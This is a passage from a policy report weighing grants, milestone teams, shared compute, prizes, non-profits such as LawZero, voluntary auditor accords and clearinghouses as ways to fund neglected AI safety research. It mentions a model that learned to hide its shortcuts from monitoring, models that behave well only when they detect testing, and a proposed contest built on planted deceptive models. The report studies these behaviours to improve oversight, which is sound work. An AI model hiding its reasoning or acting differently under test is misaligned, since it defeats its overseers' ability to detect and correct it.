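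Grants work better than a state-run lab when capable teams already exist and nobody knows which approach will succeed. They are much less suited to ongoing work, such as testing each new model.

### Paying independent teams by milestone

The US National Science Foundation is trying something between a grant and a lab. In May 2026 it announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. Each team works on a specific scientific problem, and its funding depends on milestones. The name comes from Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who, according to the American Institute of Physics, proposed 25 such organisations in August 2025.

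A standard project grant suits a professor with a few students but is a poor fit for a project that needs 30 engineers for five years and produces a tool instead of papers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* argues that philanthropists have shown what such teams can do but can't afford enough of them. It also notes that Pierre Azoulay of MIT doubts government funding is the right way to expand independent labs.

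X-Labs have done no AI safety work so far. The first two topics were scientific instruments and quantum hardware. In September NSF added AI for physical systems and previewed two more, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". The first seven teams NSF intends to fund, announced in December, all work on scientific instruments. NSF wants teams to turn early ideas into commercially viable platforms that private investors will take over. That goal is nearly the opposite of this report's neglect test, since a good method for catching a deceptive model might never interest an investor.

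Some of the X-Labs money may not add to total research funding either. *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘* (Buntz, 2026) reported that NSF's core budget faced a proposed 55 percent cut when the agency announced the programme. If Congress made a cut of that size, X-Labs would partly replace research that ordinary grants used to support.

The format could still work for a safety project with a clear endpoint, such as software that lets outsiders examine a company's model without being able to copy it. The government could stop paying after a missed milestone, which is much easier than closing an agency. But a team that has to set its milestones at the start would struggle with a problem that changes every few months.

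### Lending researchers computers

Some researchers have good questions but not enough chips to answer them. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024, Dean Ball compared Stanford University, which had several hundred Nvidia H100 chips, with Meta, which expected to have 350,000 by the end of that year. He wrote that the top AI companies had already tried most of the ideas that academics were trying, often on a larger scale. Since companies also keep much of what they learn secret, he thought it crucial that public research "at least keep pace, if not necessarily lead the way".

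Ball, who is unenthusiastic about regulation, presented public computing as something useful a government could build instead of telling developers what to do. He considered the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which started in January 2024, a sensible beginning, but expected owning the machines to be much cheaper in the long run than renting them from companies. The task force that planned the resource put its full cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the operations center NSF announced in September 2026 should help expand access.

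At the planned cost, the resource would have about $430 million a year. Spent entirely on chips, that would pay for about 1,700 experiments of the size that Tice and colleagues used to study the effect of stories about evil AI. No single lab could think of that many good experiments, so shared computers are the better choice when a field has many open questions and many people who could work on them. But Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than $430 million a day, so public researchers can't match companies in scale. They have a better chance of keeping up in understanding AI, because much of that work can use open-weight models.

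Free computing time doesn't give researchers access to closed models or ensure that they work on neglected questions. A professor may prefer to use it to make small improvements to a chatbot. The operations center could reserve a share of the time for safety research, but it would then be setting part of the research agenda, as a lab does.

### Prizes and promises to buy

With a prize, the government pays only for success. In the earlier example, a project costs 10 and has one chance in five of earning the firm 40, for an average return of 8. A prize of slightly more than 10 raises the average return above the cost, so a firm that doesn't mind risk goes ahead. A purchase commitment works similarly, but the government promises to buy a certain quantity of a product at a set price if someone develops it.

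These methods have worked when the funder could describe the result in advance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree, and a voyage to the West Indies could test whether a method was accurate enough. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers knew which diseases and strains the vaccines had to cover.

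Some AI research has results that can be very hard to find but are much easier to check. Ammann describes one example, certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that prove a system has some property, such as a power grid staying stable. A government could publish a precise description of what a widely used program must never do and pay the first team whose proof passes an automatic checker. It wouldn't need to know anything about the team or its methods. A flawless proof of the wrong property protects nobody, though, so people would still have to check the description carefully.

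Much alignment research has no such endpoint. Suppose a government had offered a prize for halving how often a model openly considers taking shortcuts. Google's accidental training penalty, described earlier, would have met that target, even though it made the model harder to monitor because the model then hid a larger share of its shortcuts. A better rule might have avoided this mistake, but researchers learned about the problem from the experiment, and nobody can yet write a rule for judging whether a model has no harmful goals.

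Purchase commitments look more promising for languages with little written text. A government could promise a fixed price for each hour of accurately transcribed speech, up to a limit, and pay native speakers to check a sample. The people making the recordings would need some money in advance, though, because a village radio station can't wait years for a prize the way a large company can.

### A non-profit with public money

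LawZero, the lab Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing what he calls Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that Bengio wants a model that predicts and explains but has no goal of persuading people or preserving itself. An early use would be as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. The system would estimate the probability that an agent's next action was harmful, and block the action if that probability was too high.

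LawZero started with 15 people and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). That is about $20 million a year, twice the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year. In February, the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026).

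In September LawZero (2026) announced a much larger commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to use Canadian computers (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The lab now has the public funding it lacked at the start, and backing from a second country gives it some of the protection Bengio wanted from a network of labs.

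The commitment came 15 months after LawZero's launch, about as long as the US government takes to set up an FFRDC, but LawZero was already hiring and doing research during those months. A non-profit can also set its own salaries, and no single minister can replace its director. These are considerable advantages over a government lab in a long search for a new kind of AI.

LawZero intends to sell products, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, comes from the startup world. Patriquin cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security products will reach $21 billion by 2035. If the forecast is roughly right, companies won't neglect guardrails for long. The case for public money is stronger for the unusual model behind the guardrail, which may take years to develop and might not work. Ramadori said the staff would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody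 bought LawZero's. That is the right attitude for a lab meant to fill gaps in the market, but it will be harder to keep if 300 salaries come to depend on sales.

Governments can't rely on a non-profit for everything. LawZero has no legal right to see a company's unreleased model, and its board could change its aims. If Canada and Germany become its main funders, its independence will depend on the terms they set. If those governments chose its research programme, LawZero would become a state-run lab by this report's definition.

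### What companies have agreed to do

Companies hold the models, training records and logs that outsiders need, and a grant cannot buy these from a company that refuses to share them. A government can require companies to share them, or to do the neglected work themselves. The United States has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

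In December the companies and the White House added deadlines. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They promised minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

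Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which risks lenient testing. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for federal legislation, so firmer rules may still follow.

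The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the signing, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system but wouldn't choose their auditors. The Federation compares this to financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors of public companies. It prefers private auditors to a government agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence. What happened to the American testing centre in 2026 supports that worry.

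The companies with the most to hide can stay out of the fee system, though Congress could prevent this by making participation compulsory. A greater difficulty is that accreditation requires a standard for judging auditors. AI auditors may have to invent the tests they run, whereas financial auditors can draw on centuries of bookkeeping practice.

Existing labs could do some of this work. An executive order of June 2026 calls for participating developers to give the government early access, for up to 30 days, to models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that existing federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors.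 They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and developers don't fund them. The United States may therefore be better off assigning classified hacking tests to one of these centers than building a new lab for them.

Duties work best when a company can already do the work but has no reason to. A law could make companies publish training records, report accidents, release small analog models or give testers deep access before a release. If nobody knows what to require, duties work badly and companies will produce whatever paperwork satisfies the rule.

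### Is enforcement the real bottleneck?

Some campaigners for an international treaty on AI consider a public lab a distraction. They think people already know enough to forbid the most dangerous developments, and that the political will to enforce a ban is missing. They want governments to agree on "red lines" first and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new research centre wouldn't change any company's incentives, and a minister could open one to look active while avoiding a fight with the industry.

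Recent events partly support this argument. Britain has one of the world's best testing institutes but no regulator that must act on its findings, and the American accord depends on goodwill. Campaigners point out that the EU passed its AI Act before officials had settled every technical threshold. Similarly, the countries that signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals tightened its limits later, as scientists learned more.

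But inspectors need science to do their job. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, had explained how the chemicals could destroy ozone, and anyone with the right instruments can identify those chemicals. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it isn't an example of rules coming before institutions either. It has its own laboratories near Vienna to analyse the samples its inspectors collect. If an inspector with full legal powers went to Anthropic to check that a model had no hidden harmful aims, the company would have to give full access, but the inspector would still have no reliable test. After reviewing the company's own methods, METR wasn't confident that they would detect a higher risk.

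Whether enforcement or research is the bottleneck depends on the rule. Governments do not need new research to require companies to report serious incidents, guard their model weights and admit outside testers, so the bottleneck for these rules is enforcement. With today's methods, even a determined government would struggle to enforce a ban on models that deceive their overseers.

Whether a public lab would distract governments from negotiating a treaty also depends on the lab's size. Governments would need years to negotiate a €35 billion "CERN for AI", and they could use that time to negotiate a treaty instead. Britain's institute costs a tiny fraction of that, and its letter to the prime minister did not distract him from seeking an international agreement.

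### One neglected problem, option by option

A model might behave well only because it has noticed that someone is testing it. A reliable method for detecting this would be a public good, and it might discredit the safety tests of the company that paid for it.

| Option | What it could contribute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Several competing methods, tried on open-weight models | Checks on unreleased models |
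| Milestone-funded team | Reliable software that other testers can use | Upkeep after the last milestone |
| Shared computers | Experiments at several model sizes | Anyone obliged to work on the problem |
| Prize | A fair contest between methods | Someone to build and guard the contest |
| Non-profit | Patient work under one director | A right to see companies' models |
| Accord auditors | A first outside look inside each company | Independence, and an agreed method |
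| Clearinghouse with compulsory audits | Routine use of a method that works | The method |
| State-run lab | Secret test material, classified work and continuity | Enough different ideas |

Grants are the natural way to start, because it costs little to search open-weight models for signs that they can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Ten university groups could each try a different method for less than the yearly budget of a modest lab.

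A prize could show which method works, even though nobody can specify "doesn't behave differently under test" for an ordinary model. The organisers could train 20 models, ten of them to misbehave only when they see no sign of a test, and pay any team that picks out the right ten. A team that guessed would have one chance in 184,756 of winning. But a method that finds planted deception may miss deception that arises by accident in training, so someone would also have to try the winning method on real frontier models, which requires access to them.

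Only companies can provide that access, so this step needs a legal duty or an unusually generous agreement. Once the method is routine, auditors from a clearinghouse could apply it to every new release.

The permanent job left over is fairly small. Someone has to build the planted models, keep them secret, replace them after each contest, and notice when a new generation of AI defeats the method. A company can't do this for its competitors, and a grant would run out, but a few dozen people with secure computers could probably do it. They could work at the AI Security Institute in Britain and at an existing FFRDC in the United States, so neither country would have to found a new lab.
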